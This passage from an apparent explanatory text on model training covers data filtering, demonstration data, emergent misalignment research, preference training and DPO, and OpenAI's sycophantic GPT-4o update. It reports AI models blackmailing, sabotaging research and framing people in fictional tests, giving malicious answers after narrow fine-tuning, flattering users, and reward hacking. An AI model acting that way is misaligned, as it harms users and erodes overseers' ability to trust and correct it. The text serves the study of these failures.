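| All images | 29.06% | 84.21 |
| Permitted images only | 0.11% | 79.30 |
| All images, restricted branch deleted | 1.63% | 82.31 |

Filtering clearly lowered quality this time, probably because it removed more than a third of the data. The removable branch recovered about three-fifths of the lost quality on this score, but less than a third on a second test. The model trained with the branch also drew restricted things about 15 times as often as the filtered model, though still rarely.

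Filtering also worked far better here than in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, where one picture in six was still unsafe. The two tests covered different content, and a particular cartoon character is harder to assemble from other pictures than something violent, which can be drawn in countless ways.

In a smaller experiment on photographs of objects, the team removed only the names of restricted objects from the captions and did not use a separate branch. The model still learned what many of those objects looked like, so restricted material has to be separated in the model's weights as well as in the captions.

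A developer who publishes such a model must leave the restricted branch out of the download, because reattaching it brings the restricted pictures back. The developer must also list the restricted subjects before pretraining. If an artist objects a year later to imitations of her style, her work will already be spread through the shared weights, and the developer will need to remove it by other means.

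## Example answers and hand-picked images

*Demonstration data* consists of good examples for a model to imitate. For a text model, each example is usually a request followed by an answer. A small team can write a few thousand such answers, whereas a pretraining corpus is far too large to write by hand. The loss normally counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than requests. For an image model, the examples are carefully chosen pictures with accurate captions.

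### How few examples it takes

In an early demonstration from OpenAI, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on just 80 questions and answers. They chose positions on eight sensitive topics, and a professional writer wrote answers to match. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?", for instance, explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. Only 10 of the questions targeted the models' known weaknesses, while the other 70 covered broad subjects such as history and science.

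Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each text, found that the fine-tuned models' output was closer to the chosen positions. The effect was greatest in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxicity less, so training on good prose doesn't fully explain the result. Fine-tuning also replaced some old biases with new ones. The models described women less by motherhood and anatomy and more by personality, but "tomboy" became one of their top words.

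In 2022 OpenAI used demonstrations on a larger scale for InstructGPT, from which ChatGPT descends. About 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and training on these taught GPT-3 to follow an instruction instead of continuing it. OpenAI then added preference data, a step Zhou and colleagues left out in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, and in 43 percent of cases human raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45 to 76 percent.

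Image models respond the same way. In 2023, researchers at Meta pretrained an image generator, Emu, on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on about 2,000 exceptionally good photographs picked by people with some knowledge of photography. Raters found the fine-tuned model's pictures more attractive than the pretrained model's 83 percent of the time. The 2,000 photographs could not have covered every subject the raters saw, so the model must have applied the photographs' look to other subjects.

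### Selecting a behaviour the model already has

Small sets work partly because fine-tuning doesn't use the pretraining text. In the toy corpus about the nurse, the prediction settled at 0.8 because the "she" and "he" sentences pushed it in opposite directions. If a developer then fine-tunes on ten "he" sentences, there are no "she" sentences to push back, so repeated steps move the probability of "he" towards 1, even though the original corpus had a hundred sentences.

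The *superficial alignment hypothesis*, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, may explain how 80 answers can change what a model writes on other subjects. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, so it only has to learn which kind the developer wants.

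A simplified calculation shows how little evidence this could take. Suppose one writer in 1,000 in the corpus is a patient expert, and each token of the demonstrations is on average 1.1 times as likely to come from such an expert as from anyone else. After $n$ tokens, the odds that the writer is an expert are

$$\frac{P(\text{expert})}{P(\text{other})} = 1.1^{\,n} \times \frac{1}{999}$$

At $n = 100$, about one paragraph, the odds have risen from 1:999 to about 14:1. Gradient training is much less efficient, but it benefits from the same shortcut, because identifying a writer takes far less data than learning what the writer knows.

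By the same calculation, the hypothesis should fail for a kind of writer absent from the corpus, because its share would stay at zero after any number of examples. Real training can build an ability from nothing, but needs much more data. For example, removing a model's refusals takes far less fine-tuning than restoring biology knowledge that was filtered out of its training data, and the K2 team used hundreds of billions of tokens to repair gaps in skills such as working with unfamiliar agent software. LIMA's raters compared answers to general requests, which depend on style much more than working with agent software does.

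Image developers in 2026 use fine-tuning both to select a look and to improve skills. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained on 450 million captioned images, then 9 million better ones, and finally, for fine-tuning, about 650,000 chosen for quality. Choosing the images is now mostly automatic. A vision-language model scored each one from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and sharpness, and the team rejected any with watermarks, heavy blur or unreadable writing. Fine-tuning accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the images the model processed before reinforcement learning, and the team describes its effect as narrowing the output towards high quality. It also targeted a skill, since 200,000 of the fine-tuning images contained Chinese text. The model had already learned lettering from 28 million artificial images, and the later stages taught it to place writing in realistic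 scenes.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

If demonstrations select a behaviour, it matters which one they select. Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22 percent of the time in three fictional tests that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

To reduce the misconduct, the team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted acting unethically, and trained the model on them. Misconduct fell only to 15 percent, even though every example showed the right conduct in a situation nearly identical to the test.

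The team then generated new answers to the scenarios with instructions added to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and to be open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The new answers made the same decisions as the earlier ones, many of which had ignored the chance to misbehave, but also discussed the ethics of the situation. After training on the new answers, misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

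| Demonstrations | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last of these datasets, the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid is considering letting automated defences do more without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude suggests ways to speed up approvals but declines to name a new threshold, since that decision should involve the operations team, the company's leaders and perhaps regulators. The conversation is very different from a scenario in which an AI agent reads emails about its own replacement.

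The advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained on it had the best overall score for misconduct in a broader automated assessment. By contrast, the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. (Training on a test also spoils it as a measure.)

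Most of the benefit came from rewriting the advice. Claude drafted a dilemma from a section of its constitution, revised it, and answered it after being told to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then read the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it more closely. When the team skipped revising the dilemmas, misconduct was 2 percent, within the margin of error. When it skipped rewriting the answers, misconduct was 19 percent, almost as high as with no demonstrations. The first drafts also came from a model told to follow the constitution, so a developer skimming the two versions might well have accepted both.

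The experiment doesn't isolate what the rewriting improved. Kutasov and colleagues think the examples teach ethical reasoning, but a rewritten answer may also be clearer or more consistent with the others. They also don't expect good demonstrations to stop a model from learning to cheat if later reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

### Narrow bad examples and broad misconduct

Demonstrations can also have broad, unintended effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some praised Nazis, and others gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*. How often it occurs depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*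 (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security course, the broad misconduct largely disappeared, although the code was nearly the same. The apparent reason for an answer therefore mattered here too.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the effect in models trained on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misconduct than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misconduct, even though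 the model received only a score, with no bad text to imitate.

Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misconduct to 0.1 percent. Correct health advice worked almost as well. But Rao, Gong and colleagues found in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that such repairs can depend on superficial features of the data. Their model recovered after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and further bad examples did not corrupt it again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the bad examples could corrupt the repaired model again.

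Good data can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to the usual questions stayed below 0.4 percent, but it rose to 25 percent when the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template. The same weakness remained when the team fine-tuned on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good chats.

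### What could explain both results

Fine-tuning may make whatever change most easily raises the probability of the examples, which would explain both the good and bad cases. The size of the change depends on how unlikely the examples were beforehand. As in the nurse example, a word that the model already expects has little effect. The plain transcripts in the Claude experiment were the model's ordinary answers with the bad ones removed. The model would often have written something similar anyway, so they probably had only a weak effect. Insecure code is much more surprising from a normally careful assistant, so it would have a larger effect.

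Kutasov and colleagues also found that putting an instruction to be ruthless in front of the good answers during training reduced misconduct more than the answers alone did, presumably because the instruction made those answers less expected. *Inoculation prompting* reverses this by putting a request for bad behaviour in front of the bad examples, so that they require less change to the model's usual character. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that this prevents misconduct on the standard questions, but the misconduct returned when a prompt resembled the inoculating one, even if its meaning was the opposite.

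The principle also needs to explain why the change spreads to other subjects. A model could learn a narrow rule, such as adding flaws to Python code. But if pretraining has already taught it to imitate malicious characters, making the assistant more like one of them makes both the flawed code and the character's other behavior more likely. Examples of good behavior can also fit different characters. A transcript in which an AI merely ignores a temptation could come from a principled character or from one that didn't notice the opportunity. An answer that gives its reasons fits the principled character much better.

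Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for the malicious character when they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after bad fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responded to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the corrupted models misbehave less.

Nadaf looked for such a pattern in an open model of 14 billion parameters before fine-tuning it on bad examples. The model read the same answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and the difference in its internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, broad misconduct fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. But the block also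 stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the narrow behaviour can be separated from the broad misconduct.

The character probably comes from stories and arguments on the web. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for those that most activated such features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these pages mostly made models incoherent, but when a language model rewrote the same material as requests and replies, fine-tuning on the rewritten version produced misconduct in up to 10 percent of answers. One interpretation is that the examples attach a character the model had already learned to the role of assistant.

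Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chat format or the machine-written style made the difference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) points to the format, because training on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum also caused broad misconduct. The most downvoted answers did the most damage, but the most upvoted ones also did some, which is hard to explain by the model taking on a malicious character. Some of the misconduct may come from the model forgetting its safety training, which almost any new data can cause.

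Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the corrupted models behaved worse on questions closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Models that were only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. The same fine-tuning content caused about half as much misconduct when the team presented it as programming tasks instead of requests for advice.

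They also found no single direction of misconduct in the models' internal activity. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised misconduct in a second model, trained on bad medical advice, from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Removing the second model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent. If both models had adopted the same character, removing the first model's direction should also have lowered the second model's misconduct.

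These results rule out a complete change of character in every situation, but a weaker version is still possible. A model may learn to play a character mainly in situations that resemble its examples, as the fishing-trip answers suggest. It may also draw on more than one bad character. Wang and colleagues found several features related to sarcasm besides the one for toxic speech, and the balance between them varied with the dataset.

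Even this version has to account for large differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how much eight kinds of misconduct increased on subjects outside each dataset. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57, while the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.08 and 0.001. Qwen's unusual architecture may have limited how much of the network the training could adjust. The team's learning rate (the size of each training step) was also a tenth of the one Vetter and colleagues used, which may have reduced the effect.

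With this gentler training, the original insecure code caused no measurable misconduct on the eight standard questions, on average across the models, but it increased discriminatory answers by 0.18 on the same scale. Gemma-4-31B had a low average, but its deception rose by 0.43, although deception was already common in all the models before fine-tuning.

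## Preference data: which output raters liked better

Unlike demonstrations, preference data includes worse outputs beside better ones, so it can also teach a model what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to describe the misconception, but it shouldn't state it as fact half the time. Cross-entropy training on ordinary text pulls the model towards whatever people write, as it pulled the nurse sentence towards 0.8. When a rater marks the true answer as better, training can pull the model towards that answer instead.

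### From choices to scores

A rater reads a request and two answers, and picks one. The usual way to turn many such choices into numbers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, called its *reward*, and that raters choose the higher-scoring answer more often the larger the gap:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

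If outputs A and B have the same reward, raters split evenly between them. If A's reward is higher by 1, 73 percent of raters choose A, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent do. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these percentages the same.

A reward model estimates these scores, including for answers that no rater has read. Developers usually start from a fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For a request $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

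$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is the same kind of penalty as in next-token prediction. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41.

The calculation treats agreement among raters as strength of preference. An answer everybody likes slightly better gets a huge lead, while one that 60 percent love and 40 percent mildly dislike gets a lead of only 0.41.

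### From scores to a changed model

The developer now adjusts the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The standard objective also includes a penalty for changing too much:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the *reference model*, is a frozen copy from before this stage. The *KL divergence*, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, so it starts at zero and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model scores wrongly, or the same top-scoring answer every time.

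The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability is the old one times a factor that depends on the reward, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores 1 point higher than every alternative and $\beta = 0.5$, its factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times theirs.

| Probability before | After, with β = 0.5 | After, with β = 0.1 |
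|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the higher penalty, the same preference makes a common answer the default but leaves a rare one rare. The pretraining corpus and the demonstrations set the probabilities in the left-hand column, so they still affect the output after training on raters' preferences. A developer can override them by lowering $\beta$, but no setting can produce an answer whose starting probability is zero. Real models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but reinforcement learning uses answers that the model itself writes, so the reward model will practically never score an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing.

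Nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over all possible answers. Developers therefore approach the solution gradually, by reinforcement learning.

### Training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, avoids the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to give the reward in terms of the two language models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

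Two answers to the same request have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs only the pairs and the two language models:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

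The two models are identical at the start of training, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the value for a coin toss. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at $\beta = 0.5$ falls to 0.41. The pairs that the model ranks badly wrong change its parameters most. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

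In its developers' tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at summarising and single-turn dialogue. It is also simpler and needs less computation, and later versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen used it. However, the pairs of answers it trains on are often fixed in advance. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) explains that the model may then train on answers it would hardly ever write. A reward model can score new answers as the language model changes, but it may become less accurate as those answers grow less like the ones it was trained on.

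Image generators need another adjustment. A diffusion model can reach the same picture by many routes from noise, so the probability of a finished picture is impractical to compute. *Diffusion-DPO*, from 2023, uses the error in estimating noise instead. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out the approximations behind it. For a picture $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ added, let

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

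This is how much worse the model in training estimates the noise than the reference model does. The loss is then

$$L = -\ln\sigma\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta(x_w)-\Delta(x_l)]\big)$$

where $\kappa$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Training makes the model better at cleaning up the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. Because only the difference counts, the loss can fall even while the model gets worse at both pictures, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one.

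### Contractors and users as raters

To train InstructGPT's reward model, contractors ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking is efficient because a single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. The team solved this by processing all of a prompt's pairs at once.

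Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These gains come partly from training on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several standard language tests, but adding back the pretraining objective, which kept the model training on ordinary text, recovered much of the loss.

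The contractors agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. To test whether the reward model could predict the preferences of new people, the team divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on the new group and 72.4 percent on the familiar ones. The drop was small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have captured the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, rather than human values in general. Those preferences also depended on the instructions, which put helpfulness first when contractors labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

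ChatGPT's users supply another kind of preference data when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. For illustration, suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal, but 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the flattering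 reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 50 percent, it scores 0.5 points higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, this change in weighting raises the odds of flattery over frankness from 0.45 to 2.7 times the reference model's odds, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

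OpenAI's early explanation did not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. Still, a click records only how a reply felt when the user read it, and the harm from bad advice can take months to appear. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

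### Whose judgments developers collect

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents for six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the useful information dates from 2022 and 2023. About half of InstructGPT's contractors were in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and 90 percent had a university degree. The raters in Anthropic's early work were all in the United States, and 68 percent were white. For later models, the companies mostly didn't disclose who the raters were, and it is unclear from some documents whether they used human comparisons at all. Claude was the only one of the six families with published preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early work.

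The make-up of the rater group can affect the model's answers more than a head count suggests. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A and 40 prefer B, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the trained model with $\beta = 1$ gives A 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters. That share rises to 69 percent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 98 percent with $\beta = 0.1$. At 98 percent, the 40 raters who prefer B would get it about once in fifty tries. Replacing 20 of the raters who prefer A with people who prefer B would reverse the result.

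Chalkidis also cites 2023 research in which models trained this way reflected the views of liberal, well-paid and well-educated Americans, while base models were closer to moderate people on low incomes. Raters alone don't account for this difference, because demonstrations and company rules also changed the models.

Some researchers have recruited more widely. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, has participants in 75 countries, who often chose to discuss gender, religion and politics (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025, *VAL-Bench*). This makes disagreements between groups visible. However, if a developer pools all the answers and fits one reward model to them, the model still mostly reflects the largest group's preferences.

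Developers also increasingly use language models as raters, because they are cheap and because people often disagree about complicated reasoning or code. But Song says these judges tend to favour long answers, the first answer shown and answers from their own model family. Developers can counter these biases by swapping the order of the answers, correcting for length and using judges from other families. These corrections don't show whose taste the judge learned from its own training data.

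### Preferences for pictures

Image researchers had little open preference data until *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected it through a website where people could generate images for free. A user typed a prompt, received two images from versions of Stable Diffusion, and picked one or declared a tie. The site then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The team trained on 583,747 of these examples from 4,375 users reached through social media.

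Pick-a-Pic's reward model, PickScore, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on users' choices between pairs of images. It predicted users' choices with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 56.8 percent for random guessing. People scored 68.0 percent, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what each user had in mind. PickScore sometimes scored a prettier image higher than one that followed the prompt more closely.

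The simplest way to use such a score does not change the generator's weights. Kirstain and colleagues generated several images per prompt, using different noise and slightly different wording, and kept the one that PickScore rated highest. Raters preferred that image to the ordinary output 71 percent of the time.

Diffusion-DPO changes the weights instead. Its developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on Pick-a-Pic, and the result beat the original about two-thirds of the time in majority votes of five raters. Salesforce's *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences* also reports comparisons with two commercial models of the time:

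| Opponent | Wins for the original | Wins after Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 5.1 | 42% | 51% |
| Meta's Emu | 39% | 46% |

These comparisons used only 346 and 200 prompts, so the trained model may have been only as good as both. Newer methods from 2025, such as Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, return to scoring images. They generate a group of images for each prompt, score every image, and train the model towards those that score above the group's average. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO improved complicated compositions, lettering and appeal to raters.

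This kind of training also gives a model's pictures a common style. Salesforce describes a widely shared taste for "detailed exciting imagery", and the trained model produced more of it. Although nobody had set out to improve how the model drew people, it got better at that too, presumably because users kept rejecting pictures with distorted bodies.

Preference training tends to reduce variety. If a model draws a dramatic sky half the time and a plain one otherwise, two pictures from the same prompt have a 50 percent chance of having different skies. If the dramatic sky's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, training lowers that chance to 21 percent. Lamba and colleagues still list loss of variety as a hazard in the field, along with *reward hacking*, in which a generator finds images that score well without looking better. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* found a narrow range in recent generators,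 which is consistent with this effect, but those generators also differ from older ones in their captions and training images, so the finding isn't clear evidence that preference training is responsible.

The same arithmetic applies to who appears in a picture. If raters choose a picture of a male engineer over an equally good one of a female engineer 55 percent of the time, the gap is 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, a generator that drew men 90 percent of the time would now draw them 93 percent of the time. This small change adds to any bias the captions caused. If raters preferred the less common picture, the generator would shift toward drawing women instead.

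A single reward also hides differences between people. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used this to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons. Separate rewards suit matters of taste, such as colour, but are less suitable for a picture that other people will see.

### Keeping the best of four

Midjourney and many other image tools show four versions of a picture and let the user enlarge a favourite. People then post their favourites online, where they can end up in the next training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that under certain assumptions this loop trains models towards what users prefer, as preference training does, even though nobody records the rejected pictures or builds a reward model.

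In their setup, a model generates $K$ outputs, a user keeps one according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the next model trains only on what users kept. As $K$ becomes large, each round changes the probability of an output $x$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}$$

Every round multiplies by $e^{r(x)}$ again, so after $t$ rounds the total factor is $e^{t\,r(x)}$, the same as in the solution from preference training with $\beta = 1/t$. Two rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.5$, so an output with a reward lead of 1 would again go from 50 to 88 percent. With only four candidates the shift is smaller, and the same output reaches 68 percent after one round and 82 percent after two.

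If the loop runs long enough, the average reward approaches its maximum and rewards stop varying between outputs. The model ends up producing only the highest-scoring kinds of output that the original model could make. Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, using a classifier in place of human users and keeping 2,500 of 50,000 generated images in each round. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator converged on aeroplanes. The ten categories still became unequally common when the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the category, because some categories were easier to classify.

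Real images slow this down. When two-thirds of the training images in each round were real, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off. The team also proved a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data, but with four candidates the limit holds only if curated images make up less than a quarter of the mixture.

The proofs assume that everyone shares one fixed reward with an upper limit, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and, for the results on curated outputs, that each new model can copy its training distribution perfectly. The results depend heavily on the assumption of shared taste. Suppose 60 percent of users favour picture A by 1 point, 40 percent favour B by the same amount, and each user sees a very large number of candidates. If both groups choose according to the formula, A's share settles at about 72 percent instead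 of growing to 100, because the minority keeps posting B, which keeps it in the training data.

The web also differs from the setup because people post pictures for being funny or grotesque, and developers filter what they collect. But the parts of the loop exist. JourneyDB, an image dataset, consists of Midjourney pictures that users chose to enlarge, and researchers have found generated images in LAION-5B. LAION's collection of attractive images includes generated ones selected with the help of a model that predicts human ratings. The raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich countries, according to the documentation that Ferbach and colleagues cite. A user who saves a favourite may therefore influence the next model without knowing it.

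### Whether preferences are values

Critics object that picking an output isn't the same as valuing it. Chalkidis complains that "value" is often a grand name for narrow customer-service goals. The GPT-4o update supports the objection, since users in the trial liked a model that OpenAI later decided it shouldn't have released.

A developer can ask raters which answer is more accurate, or which one they would still defend after checking the facts, instead of which one they enjoy. The same mathematics applies, and the reward will reflect the question asked. This answers the complaint about flattery well, provided that developers pay for the slower judgments. It doesn't help with disagreements that a single score can't express. If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The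 best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the reward model would treat these people as indifferent even though they have firm opinions.

Another reply is to write the values down. Anthropic's constitution, which draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, gives a model principles for judging answers, so the standard no longer has to be inferred from clicks. VAL-Bench, by Gupta and colleagues, offers a hint about the effect. It asks a model to explain why it believes one side of a controversy and, separately, why it believes the other. On a scale where 100 means a consistent position, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 19. But refusing both requests also counts as consistent, and a model that argues whichever side the user names may only be following instructions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score 100 with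 consistently terrible views.

Written principles make the company's choices easier to see, but the company still makes them. Chalkidis describes a 2024 experiment meant to change this by training a model on a constitution written with input from about 1,000 American adults. The resulting model showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and it engaged more with contentious subjects. He found no sign that any major developer had adopted such a process for its main models.

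## Evaluation data: how a test shapes what it measures

A company can train 20 versions of a chatbot and release only the one that scores best on a test. Users then get the behavior the test rewards, even though the company trained none of the versions on the test's questions.

### Choosing the best of twenty

Suppose the 20 versions are equally good, and the test measures each one with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. (A test of 2,500 questions is about this precise for a model that gets half of them right.) Some version will be lucky. With $n$ versions, the top score exceeds the true value by an average of

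$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

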